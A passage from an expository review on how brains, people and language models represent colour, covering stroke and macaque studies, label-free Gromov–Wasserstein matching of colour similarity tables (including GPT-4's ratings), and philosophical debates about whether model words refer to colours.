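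To measure the visual code, the team scanned each person's brain while showing them grey pictures of fruit and vegetables and asking whether the skin is usually red. The analysis covered 14 foods. It left out chillies, which can be red, green or yellow, and watermelons, because people were unsure whether the question was about the skin or the flesh. The team built a similarity matrix from the activity in colour-responsive parts of the ventral visual cortex and compared it with the person's own ratings of how alike the foods' colours are. They removed the effects of shape, general meaning and simple visual features, and used the remaining correlation as their measure of the strength of the person's colour code.

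The researchers measured the connections with a scan that tracks how water moves through the brain. Water moves most easily along intact nerve fibres, so less directional movement suggests damage. They traced the routes from the ventral visual cortex to six language areas in the healthy participants and measured the same routes in the patients.

Outside the scanner, people took two tests of colour knowledge using 30 fruits and vegetables. In one, they heard a colour word and judged whether it suited the item shown in a grey picture. In the other, which used no colour words, they judged whether a coloured picture had the right colour. The team combined the two scores.

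The most important connection ran to the upper outer part of the left anterior temporal lobe. The table gives rank correlations across patients, adjusted for the total size of the damage.

| What the team compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Left connection and strength of the visual colour code | 0.56 |
| Left connection and colour knowledge | 0.46 |
| Visual colour code and colour knowledge | 0.11 (not significant) |
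| Matching right connection and visual colour code | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Matching right connection and colour knowledge | −0.08 (not significant) |
| Connection from early visual areas and visual colour code | 0.23 (not significant) |

Patients with more damage to the left connection therefore tended to have a weaker colour code in the visual cortex and to know less about the colours of things. Both results held when the team controlled for damage at either end of the connection, the pathway from early visual areas and the time since the stroke. Another route, to an area further back in the left temporal lobe, also correlated with the visual code (0.46), but that correlation fell to 0.03 after controlling for the main connection.

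### What the lesions can show

Stroke studies have an advantage over ordinary brain imaging, because poor knowledge of fruit colours can't have caused the damage. But researchers can't choose where a stroke occurs, and one blocked artery often damages several neighbouring pathways. About half of the connection's volume overlapped with one large bundle of fibres and a quarter with another, and both bundles have many functions besides colour. Some of the variation among patients may also predate their strokes, since the healthy people with a better-preserved connection on the scan also knew more about colours (0.42).

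The effect may not be specific to colour. Patients with a more damaged connection were also worse at matching words to pictures of food and at matching colour names to colour patches. When Liu and colleagues controlled for how well patients recognised the foods, the correlation between the state of the connection and colour knowledge fell to 0.32, slightly short of statistical significance. It stayed significant, at 0.37, when they controlled for how well patients matched colour names to patches.

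The results also don't show that damage to the connection reduces knowledge by weakening the visual code. If it did, patients with weaker visual codes should have known less about colours, but the correlation between the two was only 0.11. The team points out that it deliberately chose patients with little damage to the visual area, and that people may also draw on knowledge stored elsewhere. With only 33 patients, a correlation of 0.11 is compatible with a true value from about −0.25 to 0.44, and a correlation of 0.46 with a true value from about 0.13 to 0.70. These ranges overlap so much that the study can't establish whether the connection matters more to knowledge than the visual code does.

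The connection may have mattered only because patients had to link pictures to the word "red". The team thinks this unlikely, because all the patients could match "red" to a red patch and one of the two knowledge tests used no colour words. But on that test alone the correlation was 0.30 and not statistically significant, compared with 0.41 on the test with colour words. A partly verbal explanation therefore remains possible, although the two correlations did not differ significantly.

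Ostarek and Bottini describe other patients who see colours normally but no longer know the colours of things, and some who have lost colour vision but still know what colours things are. Separate brain areas might handle colour vision and colour knowledge, but a single area could also handle both. A person would then lose colour vision if damage cut off that area's input from the eyes, or colour knowledge if it cut off input from the rest of the brain. Some patients might also only seem to have kept their colour knowledge, because the words "grass" and "green" go together so often that they can answer without thinking of a colour.

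The connection to language may help the visual cortex to represent red as something that strawberries and tomatoes share. One unusual patient with damage to the left ventral visual cortex could still see colours, say what colour a thing usually is and spot wrongly coloured objects. But the patient had great difficulty naming colours and could not reliably match a patch to the remembered colour of an object in a grey picture. Both of the tasks the patient struggled with require separating the colour from the object. In the stroke study, too, a person's colour code was strong if the brain grouped different foods by colour alone.

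### Colour memory in monkeys

*Object color knowledge representation occurs in the macaque brain* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2024), by another team that includes Bi, reports a search for the visual code in three macaques, to test whether it can exist without language. The monkeys knew six foods from their laboratory diet: strawberries and watermelon (red), cabbage and kiwi (green), and bananas and corn (yellow). They first saw grey pictures of the foods in an fMRI scanner, and later saw plain red, green and yellow stripes. The team used the stripes to find seven patches of visual cortex that respond more to coloured stripes than to grey ones.

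The team trained a simple classifier to tell from the activity in a patch which colour of stripes a monkey was looking at. They then gave it the activity produced by the grey pictures. In six of the seven patches, it picked the food's usual colour more often than the one in three expected by chance. So a grey strawberry evoked a pattern somewhat like the one for red stripes. The food's shape could not easily explain this, because the classifier was trained only on stripes.

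In another test, the monkeys saw foods in their normal colours and with red and green swapped, such as a green strawberry. Both sets contained the same shapes and colours, so telling them apart required a memory of which colour belongs to which food. A classifier could distinguish the sets using activity in two of the patches, although the result was statistically significant in only two of the three monkeys individually. As with probes in language models, a classifier can show that information is present but not that the animal uses it.

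Zhao and colleagues showed that a primate brain can store the colours of familiar things in its visual areas without language. This is compatible with the stroke study, because the visual code in people might develop from seeing and later come to depend on language areas. But the connection might also carry something other than language, since the anterior temporal lobe helps to store knowledge about objects in both monkeys and people, and an area that responds to sentences may have other functions. Damaging the corresponding connection in monkeys would help to decide between these explanations. If their colour code also weakened, the effect in stroke patients would not have to come from the loss of language.

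## Can relations alone reveal which colour is which?

The engineer with the unlabelled diagram can measure how similarly the network treats each pair of code numbers and put the results in a similarity matrix with unnamed rows. She can build a second matrix, with named rows, by asking people to rate how similar colours look. If only one way of pairing the rows makes the two matrices agree, she can work out which code number goes with which colour. Whether this works depends on how irregular the arrangement of colours is and how closely the network's version follows the human one.

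### Four hues on a circle

Suppose red, yellow, green and blue are evenly spaced around a circle, at the corners of a square. Neighbours are 1 unit apart and opposites are 1.41 apart. Of the 24 ways to put the four names on the corners, eight preserve every distance. For example, one moves every name along by one corner, and another swaps only red and green. Even with perfect measurements, the engineer could not tell which of the eight was right. Adding more evenly spaced hues does not help, because n hues allow 2n distance-preserving arrangements.

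The six distances between Ekman's four colours range from 0.61 to 1.81 and are all different, so any relabelling changes at least one of them. But two of the distances are 1.80 and 1.81, and a small measurement error could reverse their order. Tables from two different sources never agree exactly, so researchers look for the pairing of colours with the least disagreement.

### Matching without labels, step by step

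Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport is a method of searching for that pairing. It starts with two distance tables, D and D′, which researchers usually rescale so that the largest distance in each is 1. A third table, Γ, records the pairing. In the simplest case, Γ(i,k) is 1 if item i in the first table goes with item k in the second, and 0 if it does not. The cost of a pairing is

cost = Σ |D(i,j) − D′(k,l)|² Γ(i,k) Γ(j,l)

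The sum runs over every i and j in the first table and every k and l in the second. The product of the two Γ values is 0 unless i is paired with k and j with l, so the sum includes only the squared differences between distances that correspond under the pairing.

Ekman's four colours and their wavelengths, compared earlier with the labels in place, provide a small test. The table shows the mismatch for the correct pairing and for one that swaps the wavelengths of green and yellow.

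| Pair of colours | Distance on the map | Wavelength gap, correct pairing | Squared difference | Wavelength gap, green and yellow swapped | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, green | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Blue, yellow-green | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.04 |
| Blue, yellow | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Green, yellow-green | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
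| Green, yellow | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| Yellow-green, yellow | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| Total | | | 0.34 | | 0.47 |

The formula counts each pair twice, which doubles both totals. The correct pairing has the lowest total of all 24, and the average is 0.99. So the distances alone are enough to match these colours to their wavelengths, though the swapped pairing's total is fairly close.

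Ninety-three colours allow about 10¹⁴⁴ pairings, far too many to try. The method therefore lets Γ contain fractions, so a colour can be matched partly to one counterpart and partly to another. The computer starts from a random Γ and adjusts it until no small change lowers the cost. An extra term in the cost, whose weight researchers vary, favours spread-out pairings and makes the search easier. Because a search can get stuck at a poor solution, researchers run it from many starting points and keep the result with the lowest cost. They look at the labels only after choosing that result, and count a colour as matched if its largest entry in Γ is in the right column.

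Differences in how people and models use a rating scale can also make matching less accurate. *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips* (2025) matched people's responses with those of AI models. To correct for these differences, it first gave both tables the same set of values while keeping each table's own ranking of the pairs.

### GPT-4 and 93 colours

In *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, Genji Kawakita and colleagues applied the method to ratings of 93 colours from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness. People rated pairs of colours from 0 (very similar) to 7 (very different). GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated every pair five times from the colours' hexadecimal codes. The team also calculated distances in RGB (red, green and blue) and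 in CIELAB, where they used a newer formula than straight-line distance. They ran 500 searches for each comparison. The table compares each source with the people who have typical colour vision.

| Source | Correlation with labels in place | Colours matched without labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| CIELAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| Colour-blind people | 0.57 | 7.5% |
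| Chance | 0 | 1.08% |

CIELAB's correlation was nearly as high as GPT-4's, yet only four of its 93 colours matched, compared with 85 of GPT-4's. This is possible because the correlation measures how well the correct pairing fits, while the matching rate depends on whether some wrong pairing fits even better. Wrong pairings can fit well because the arrangement of colours is nearly symmetrical, so an arrangement that is stretched in the wrong places may fit best when rotated or flipped. Two tables can therefore have much in common even when their matching rate is low.

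The matching rate also treats all errors alike. GPT-3.5 matched only 11 colours exactly, but most of the others were matched to similar colours. This was not true of the CIELAB colours.

The source of GPT-4's arrangement is less clear. Neither of the two colour formulas reproduced it, so GPT-4 was probably not just subtracting one code from another. It could have used the codes to identify each colour and then drawn on what people write about colours. That would fit Marjieh and colleagues' finding that colour names worked almost as well as codes. GPT-4 is also less likely to have memorised these human ratings, because they were much newer than Ekman's.

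GPT-4 also learned from images, so its 91.4 per cent is not evidence of what text alone can teach. The text-only GPT-3.5 is a cleaner test and did far worse, though it was also a weaker model. A version of GPT-4 that saw patches of colour matched slightly fewer colours than the version that read colour codes. Kawakita's team adds that a shared language may have helped, since the people came from an English-speaking region and GPT-4 probably learned mostly from English. The team had only GPT-4's ratings, not its activations, so it could not tell whether the activations have the same arrangement.

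### Matching people with people

Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, used the same human ratings to match groups of people with each other. They drew two separate groups of 128 people at random, estimated a distance table for each and matched the tables without labels. They did this 20 times for each kind of comparison. The second and third columns of figures count a colour as matched if its correct counterpart had one of the three or five largest entries in Γ, respectively.

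| Groups | Best match is right | Right colour in best three | Right colour in best five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical vision with typical vision | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical vision with colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

People with typical vision matched each other less well than GPT-4 had matched them, but the comparison among people used smaller groups, whose tables were much noisier. Each person rated at most 162 of the 4,371 possible pairs, which gives an average of at most about 16 ratings per pair for all 426 people and about five for a group of 128. The result therefore does not show that GPT-4 is more like people than they are like each other.

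Noise cannot explain the failure to match people with typical vision to colour-blind people, because the groups were the same size and colour-blind groups matched each other well. In one example, the two tables still correlated at 0.66. Kawakita and colleagues think the match failed because reds and greens lie close together for colour-blind people, even though the rest of the arrangement is similar. In their simulations, pairs of tables that correlated at about 0.7 could match almost perfectly or no better than chance. Whether two arrangements match therefore depends on where they differ as well as how much.

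The study could not compare individuals, which Kawakita and colleagues estimate would take more than 4,000 ratings from each person. Masafumi Oizumi, one of the researchers, says in the University of Tokyo's *Is my red your red?* (2025) that the study therefore shows nothing about individual differences. The groups' averages could match even if some members of each group had unusual colour spaces. A match between groups also does not establish that colours look the same to both. The philosopher Keith Allen makes this point in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, as do the researchers themselves.

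### Children and adults

In a related study, Yusuke Moriguchi and colleagues tested whether the arrangement changes with age (Kyoto University, *Do you see what I see?*, 2025). They asked Japanese children aged 3 to 12, Chinese children aged 6 to 8, and Japanese adults to rate how similar each pair of nine colours looked on a four-point scale, using a touch panel that even three-year-olds could manage. The arrangement was nearly the same at every age, although children's use of colour names changes a great deal over those years. For some pairs, the ratings moved gradually towards those of adults as children got older.

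Bosten and Franklin (2025) argue in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age* that even these gradual changes may not be real. Suppose adults always rate a pair of colours 1 on a scale from 1 to 4. A child who agrees with them but answers at random 20% of the time will average 1.3, because random answers can only raise the average. If the child answers at random only 5% of the time by the age of 12, the average drops to about 1.08, even though the child's view of the colours hasn't changed. When Bosten and Franklin added noise of this kind to the adults' answers, they reproduced the reported age differences.

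This criticism does not undermine the overall similarity between children and adults. But the analysis that Bosten and Franklin reproduced correlated each participant's ratings with the adult average, pair by pair. This method matches a child's red with an adult's red from the start, so it does not show that the relations alone would reveal the correspondence. Nine colours may also be too few to show whether they would.

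### More concepts, fewer ambiguities

Other concepts can break the symmetry that makes colours hard to match. Suppose the engineer adds blood to the four evenly spaced hues. If blood is close to red and equally far from yellow and blue, only two of the eight relabellings still preserve every distance: the original and the one that swaps yellow with blue. If she then adds the sea, close to blue but not at the same distance as blood is from red, only the original remains. She needs no labels for blood or the sea, because their positions distinguish them.

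The psychologists Roads and Love (2019), in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, tested how much a larger set of concepts helps. They made one set of embeddings from words that occur together in web pages and another from objects that occur together in photographs. They then paired the two sets in thousands of different ways, from almost all wrong to entirely right, and checked whether pairings with more correct matches also made the two similarity matrices agree more closely. They measured this with a rank correlation:

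| Number of concepts | Correlation between accuracy and fit |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.96 |
| 300 | 0.98 |

A good fit was almost no guide to whether a pairing was right with ten concepts, but an excellent one with 300. This is because each concept has a pattern of similarities to the others that no other concept shares, which Roads and Love call a "unique signature". Adding sounds as a third source of information also helped when there were few concepts. Mixing up a pear and a violin worsened the fit about eight times as much as mixing up a pear and an apple, so the remaining errors tend to be between similar concepts.

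Roads and Love add that no matching is possible if all concepts are equally similar to one another. Their results show that large sets of concepts contain enough information for a match, but not that a learner could find the match, because Roads and Love generated the pairings themselves and did not search for the best one. Most of their image embeddings also came from lists of the objects in each photograph, which made the task easier because the images had already been divided into human concepts.

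### A few labels

Knowing a few of the answers also removes ambiguity. If the engineer learns which corner of the square is red, two of the eight relabellings remain, and learning which is yellow leaves only one. *Signatures of cross-modal alignment in children's early concepts* suggests that children could learn words in this way. For example, a child who can name zebras and giraffes hears a documentary describe the okapi in similar terms. When she later sees an unfamiliar animal at the zoo that looks a bit like both, she can guess its name, although nobody has ever pointed one out to her.

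Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether language models can do something similar. In one task, they gave GPT-3 small grids of numbers labelled "north", "east" and "northeast", then asked it to name grids showing south, west and southwest. Its first answer was right 30 per cent of the time. When they rotated all the directions together, so that "north" might mean what is usually east, it was right 29 per cent of the time. When they scrambled the names, which destroyed the relations, accuracy fell to 8 per cent.

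Their colour experiment gave similar results. GPT-3's first answer was right 23 per cent of the time with the usual codes, 21 per cent with rotated codes and 11 per cent with scrambled ones. But the prompt contained 63 labelled colours, always including red, green, blue and the three colours made by mixing two of them at full strength. Those six are spread across the whole colour space, and a model that had learned the exact relations would need fewer.

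The scoring was also generous, since "blue" counted as a right answer for "navy blue". GPT-3 could therefore have scored well by giving each new code the name of the nearest labelled colour, which would work just as well after a rotation. Patel and Pavlick report that requiring the full name lowered accuracy but left the pattern the same. This stricter test gives better evidence that GPT-3 used relations between names it had not seen paired with codes, though only for some colours.

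### Do images and text converge?

If models trained on images and models trained on text arranged concepts in the same way, an engineer could match the concepts in one to those in the other without any labels. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* argues that images and text share patterns because they record the same events, and predicts that the two kinds of model will become more alike as they grow and learn from more data.

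Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tested this directly. For each of ten everyday categories, such as cats and ships, they separately averaged an image model's embeddings of many pictures and a language model's embeddings of short texts. The two sets of averages can be paired in about 3.6 million ways, few enough for a computer to check them all. Most combinations of models matched more than the 10 per cent of categories expected by chance. The best results, 80 per cent on one set of pictures and 100 per cent on another, came from using DINOv2, an image model trained without captions.

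The method even worked, to some extent, without sorting the pictures first. Schnaus and colleagues had a program group the pictures by similarity and then matched the groups to words. This named up to 51 per cent of the pictures correctly, compared with 10 per cent by chance.

From collections of 100 categories, the team picked the subsets whose relations agreed best in images and text, which required knowing the true pairing. Matching accuracy was high for many subsets of fewer than 40 categories but fell as the subsets grew. Roads and Love, by contrast, found that more concepts make matching easier. Additional concepts make each signature more distinctive, but this helps only if both systems agree about them, and the larger sets here included finer distinctions on which images and text differed. The number of possible pairings also grows enormously with the size of the set. In one comparison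 of ten categories, a standard Gromov–Wasserstein program never found the best pairing and matched only 34 per cent of categories correctly on average, while an exhaustive search matched all of them. A failure to match can therefore be due to the search rather than to a difference in relations.

*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes one of the newer, faster methods, in which networks learn a matching from unpaired data and can then place new items in a single step. Finding a matching faster does not help if a wrong pairing fits better than the right one.

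Later tests have made full convergence look less likely. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* found that the overall similarity between image and text models rose with model size, as the hypothesis predicts, but dropped substantially after correction for chance agreement. The agreement that remained was about which items are close neighbours. Two models may both place cats near dogs but differ in how far they place either from ships, and Gromov–Wasserstein matching relies on both long and short distances.

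*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that agreement between language models and image models has stopped rising in recent language models, and that images and text share a coarse organisation but differ in the details. It also questions the assumption that there is one correct pairing of images with text, since many captions can fit one photograph and vice versa. The same is true of colours, since "red" covers thousands of shades.

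In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that no linear map can align existing image and text representations. They attribute the mismatch to the data, so they expect it to persist however large models become. They also found that vision-language models made fewer errors when their image and text parts were better aligned.

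Suitable training may still bring the relations closer together. *Platonic Reasoning* (2026) trained a text network on Wikipedia sentences, each paired with a language model's description of an imagined photograph to go with it. The network's embeddings agreed with an image model's better than those of 30 language models did, some of them thousands of times larger. To build a program that captions photographs, the paper then linked images to the text network with a rotation, a particularly simple linear map because it leaves every distance unchanged. But it used captioned photographs to find the rotation, and has not shown that the relations alone would be enough.

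## If the relations match, do the words refer to colours?

Suppose the engineer finds only one good way to pair her code numbers with people's colours, and it pairs code 2266 with red. She can now translate the code, but she still doesn't know whether 2266 refers to red things. If 14 villages lay at the same relative distances as Ekman's 14 colours, the same method would pair each village with a colour, even though no village refers to a colour.

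### Newman's objection to Russell

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that people can know only the structure of the world outside their own experience. The mathematician M. H. A. Newman, in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), compared this knowledge to what "a blind man could be told about a picture". Under his precise definition, two systems have the same structure if one can pair off their members so that two members of one system stand in its relation exactly when their partners stand in the other system's relation.

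One of his examples is a group of four people in which A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, but the other two pairs have never met. Red, yellow, green and blue have the same structure if we replace "knows" with "is next to on the hue circle".

The relation can be completely artificial. For example, we can define a relation that holds between a spoon and the moon, the moon and a bus ticket, the ticket and Portugal, and Portugal and the spoon, but between no other pairs. These four things now have the structure of the hue circle too. We can give any collection any structure in this way, provided it has the right number of members. So if we know only that some relation or other arranges a set of things in a circle, we know little more than how many things there are. Newman concluded that if Russell were right, people could know almost nothing about the outside world except the number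 of things in it.

The engineer knows more than this, because she knows which relation she measured, namely how similarly the network treats two codes. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of Russell that apply to her case. If Russell meant only that there are some relations among things, his claim gives only the number of things. If he meant that people know one definite structure, he credited them with substantial knowledge of how things are related, though not of which things they are. The engineer's unlabelled matrix gives her this second kind of knowledge. *Is Structure Not Enough?* (2022) defends Russell more fully, arguing that knowledge of structure is informative and may be the most anyone can hope to know about the physical world.

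Li, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2023) considered Newman's objection in *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements*. They fitted a map from brain scans of people reading or hearing stories to language models' representations of the same words. On held-out words, the right word was among the ten nearest to the map's prediction up to about 25 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent by chance. They argue that this result is not trivial because they compared the same specific relation in both systems, namely which words are nearest neighbours. They add that structural similarity can ground content if the system uses the relations.

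This excludes the spoon and the moon, but it doesn't connect a model's "red" to red things, because the team compared one set of representations with another. A match with the brain could help to show that the model's "red" refers to red things only if something else already connects the brain's response to those things. Shifting one model's activations along its surface of colours did change the colour name it predicted, so the activations do some work. But that work was choosing a word, and it is disputed whether that is enough.

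### Swapping what the words refer to

In the early 1980s, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that knowing which sentences of a language are true is not enough to tell what its words refer to. Suppose the world contains only a red tomato, a yellow lemon and a green leaf. The table shows what six expressions usually refer to and what they would refer to if their references were swapped.

| Expression | Usual reference | Swapped reference |
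|---|---|---|
| "the tomato" | the tomato | the lemon |
| "the lemon" | the lemon | the leaf |
| "the leaf" | the leaf | the tomato |
| "red" | the tomato | the lemon |
| "yellow" | the lemon | the leaf |
| "green" | the leaf | the tomato |

"The tomato is red" is true on both readings, because on the swapped reading "the tomato" refers to the lemon and "red" applies to the lemon. "The lemon is red" is false on both. Every other sentence also keeps its truth value, as long as words for relations are reinterpreted to match. On the swapped reading, "The lemon is between the tomato and the leaf in hue" means that the leaf is between the lemon and the tomato. Green isn't between yellow and red, so the sentence stays true only if "between" names a different relation.

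Matching without labels keeps the meaning of "distance" fixed. With four evenly spaced hues, eight of the 24 relabellings preserve every distance. If the meaning of "distance" can also change, all 24 do.

The philosopher David Lewis replied that some properties are more natural than others, because the things that have them really resemble one another, and that a word refers to the most natural property that fits the way people use it. In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) take a useful test case from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, the invented word "grue". In their version, a thing is grue if it is green and someone observes it before 2050, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Everything that people have correctly called "green" so far is also grue. For Lewis, "green" still refers to green, because green things resemble one another more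 than grue things do.

This reply is harder to apply to colour. Very different mixtures of wavelengths can affect the three types of cone in the same way, so red things may have little in common physically except their effect on human eyes. Languages also draw the borders between colours in different places. Naturalness might rule out a meaning of "red" that includes lemons but still not settle where red ends and orange begins.

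Newman foresaw a reply like Lewis's. *Russell and the Newman Problem Revisited* recounts that he thought anyone who tried to exclude "fictitious" relations would have to separate important relations from trivial ones, which is much harder to justify. The paper suggests giving priority to the relations that came first over those that people construct from them. This would favour "green" over "grue", but only because people arrived at "green" first.

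Other philosophers reply that causes fix reference. Red things, not lemons, led people to use the word "red". Putnam answered that we can reinterpret the word "cause" too. Newman had made a similar point about Russell's "causal continuity", which is only a name if we know only its structure. Defenders of the causal view reply that causes themselves fix reference, whatever the word "cause" means. This seems right, but it concedes that a word's reference depends on something other than its relations to other words. Lewis's reply concedes this too, since a language does not determine which properties are natural. The engineer would therefore need to know about the world and about the history of code 2266, and her diagram contains neither.

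### An octopus on the line

In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised a similar problem for systems trained only on text. In their story, which Coelho Mollo and Millière retell, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the messages, although it knows no English and has never seen what they describe. It then cuts the cable and answers both people itself. If one of them asks whether the red berries are ripe, the octopus may give a sensible answer without any connection to berries or to red.

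Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when someone asked it how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly, so in their version the islanders may never notice the change. The question is then whether the octopus's words mean anything, however good its answers are. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what a speaker intends to communicate. On that definition, the octopus's "red" is meaningless unless the octopus is trying to tell someone something, so the dispute is partly about which definition to use.

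Ramidi and Scharp quote a reply from the computer scientist Anders Søgaard. He argues that words used together tend to refer to things that occur together, so the patterns the octopus has learned reflect patterns in the world. Ramidi and Scharp add that an octopus with a camera could match its pictures to the words without labels, and so find out which pictures go with "coconut" or "red".

The results on label-free matching suggest this might work for a small vocabulary, though colours would be hard to match without other concepts such as blood and the sea. But it only explains how the octopus could discover what the islanders' "red" refers to. It doesn't show that the octopus's own "red" referred to anything before it had a camera.

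Ramidi and Scharp propose that a model's words have meaning because the patterns among them come, through human experience, from patterns among things. Their account has to be causal as well as structural, as one of their own examples shows. The English and Portuguese words for "dragon" have nearly the same neighbours in their languages, including the words for "serpent" and "monster", although dragons don't exist. Two words can therefore match in structure without referring to anything, so a match between two systems' words for red does not by itself show that either word refers to red.

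### Meaning without reference

"Dragon" also supports the opposite conclusion, that a word can have meaning without referring to anything. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that language models capture much of meaning without reference, because meaning comes from how a system's internal states relate to one another. Philosophers call these relations conceptual role, and Paul Churchland defended a version of this view for neural networks against Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore. The conceptual role of "red" includes being closer to orange than to green, excluding green, and being a sign of ripeness in a tomato.

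On this view, a model understands "red" to some degree, which researchers can measure. GPT-4, whose colour ratings came close to people's, has much more of the role than the small models of 2021. A person blind from birth who has learned the hue circle from conversation also has a good deal of it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that conceptual role may be enough for a word like "and", whose meaning arguably consists of the inferences it allows. They think few other words are like this. "Red" seems to be an intermediate case. Knowing the word partly means knowing how red relates to other colours, but people also use it to pick out things, and they can be wrong about which things are red. A model could represent every relation between colour words correctly and still call a blue car red.

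Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, object that human conceptual roles depend on the senses, on action and on giving reasons to other people. In their view, a model has learned only the "shadows" that this activity leaves in text. Some blind people learn the role of "red" without seeing anything red, which counts against the strongest version of this objection for colour. But they all have other senses, and they use language with other people to get things done.

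### Borrowed reference

People often refer to things they have never encountered. Someone who has heard the name of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, but knows nothing else about him, can still ask who Peano was. According to the philosopher Saul Kripke, the question is about Peano because speakers passed his name along in a chain that leads back to him.

*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) describes how Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen extend this idea to language models. Models learn from text in which people have already used words to refer, and that history of use can determine what a word refers to, whatever the model believes or has experienced. For "red", the chain leads back through many writers to people who saw red things and called them red, rather than to lemons, so it excludes Putnam's swapped reading.

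This argument is probably strongest for names. Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy accept it for a narrow class of expressions but warn against extending it to all language. A name like "Peano" needs only one bearer at the start of the chain, but "red" has to keep applying to new things, including shades nobody has named, so the word's history may not settle every case. According to Rhee, the philosopher Steffen Koch argues that models can inherit the reference of some general terms as well as names, provided the terms have the right kind of history.

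Even for names, the argument may show only that a model's output refers, not that anything inside the model does. A photocopy of a letter about Peano is about Peano, though nothing in the photocopier is. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that the comparison fails because a copier reproduces what the letter's author meant, whereas a model writes sentences that nobody has written before. This difference explains why the question arises for models, but it leaves open whether the new sentences get their reference from earlier uses of the words or from states inside the model.

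Rhee tries to fill this gap by asking how people judge whether someone else is referring to something. People cannot inspect each other's mental images, so they go by whether the person can use the word, distinguish cases, accept corrections and keep to the topic. Rhee calls this pattern a referential profile. For "red", it might include knowing that blood is red, telling red from orange, accepting correction about the colour of a dress, and recognising that "red tape" is not about colour.

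In Rhee's view, people's profiles also draw on perception, memory and emotion, but training can turn the parts recorded in language into numerical relations that guide a model's output, and this gives the model's words a derivative kind of reference. Since a profile can be more or less complete, this account could allow degrees of reference. But a superintelligent octopus would also have most of the linguistic profile, so anyone who thinks the octopus's words don't refer to anything will think the same of the model's.

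### The vector grounding problem

Coelho Mollo and Millière want to show that states inside a model can refer to things without anyone interpreting them. Their "vector grounding problem" is the question of how a list of numbers could be about anything. They think only referential grounding, a link to things in the world, can solve it, because the other four kinds of grounding connect one representation to another.

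They set two conditions, taken from philosophical theories of how brain states represent things. A state has to carry information about something, as smoke carries information about fire. It must also have the function of carrying that information, and functions come from history. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts helped their owners survive by pumping it. Functions also make error possible. A cell in the visual cortex whose function is to detect edges makes an error if it fires when there is no edge.

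A model trained on text can meet the information condition indirectly, through the people who wrote the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most people's knowledge of enriched uranium is also indirect, but their thoughts are still about uranium.

The function could come from preference tuning, a stage of training that follows learning to predict text. Developers collect people's judgements about which of two answers is better, then adjust the model's weights to make answers like the preferred ones more probable. Suppose the judges consider only accuracy and prefer an answer that calls ripe tomatoes red to one that calls them blue. The adjustment strengthens whatever internal states helped produce the right answer. If those states helped because they carried information about the colour of tomatoes, carrying that information becomes their function. If the model later calls tomatoes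 blue, it misrepresents them, but its states can still refer, because a state can only be wrong if it is about something.

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that it would be odd if such a minor part of training determined whether a model's states are about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how well a system performs is separate from whether its states refer, and that some very simple organisms have states that refer.

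A harder problem is that the judges may be wrong. If they all believed that ripe tomatoes were blue, the same procedure would strengthen the states that led the model to output that claim. When the judges are right, we cannot tell from their preferences whether the function of those states is to carry information about tomatoes or about people's beliefs about them. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard philosophers' traditional worries about exactly what a state represents as misguided, but the difference between a tomato's colour and people's opinion of it matters here.

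Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more cautiously that learning to predict text may sometimes be enough. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small network trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello. It developed activations that recorded which squares held the current player's pieces and which held the opponent's. When researchers altered the record for one square, the network's predictions changed to match. Tracking the board was an efficient way to predict moves, so training favoured it. But Othello has fixed rules and a small board, while people write about colours in many different ways. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect this kind of grounding only in limited domains.

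They suggest that the examples in a prompt can also set a task in which success depends on the world, and they cite Patel and Pavlick's experiment with colour codes. That experiment is weak support for the claim, because GPT-3 did almost as well with rotated codes as with the usual ones. A right answer depended on the pairings in the prompt, not on which colours the codes produce on a screen.

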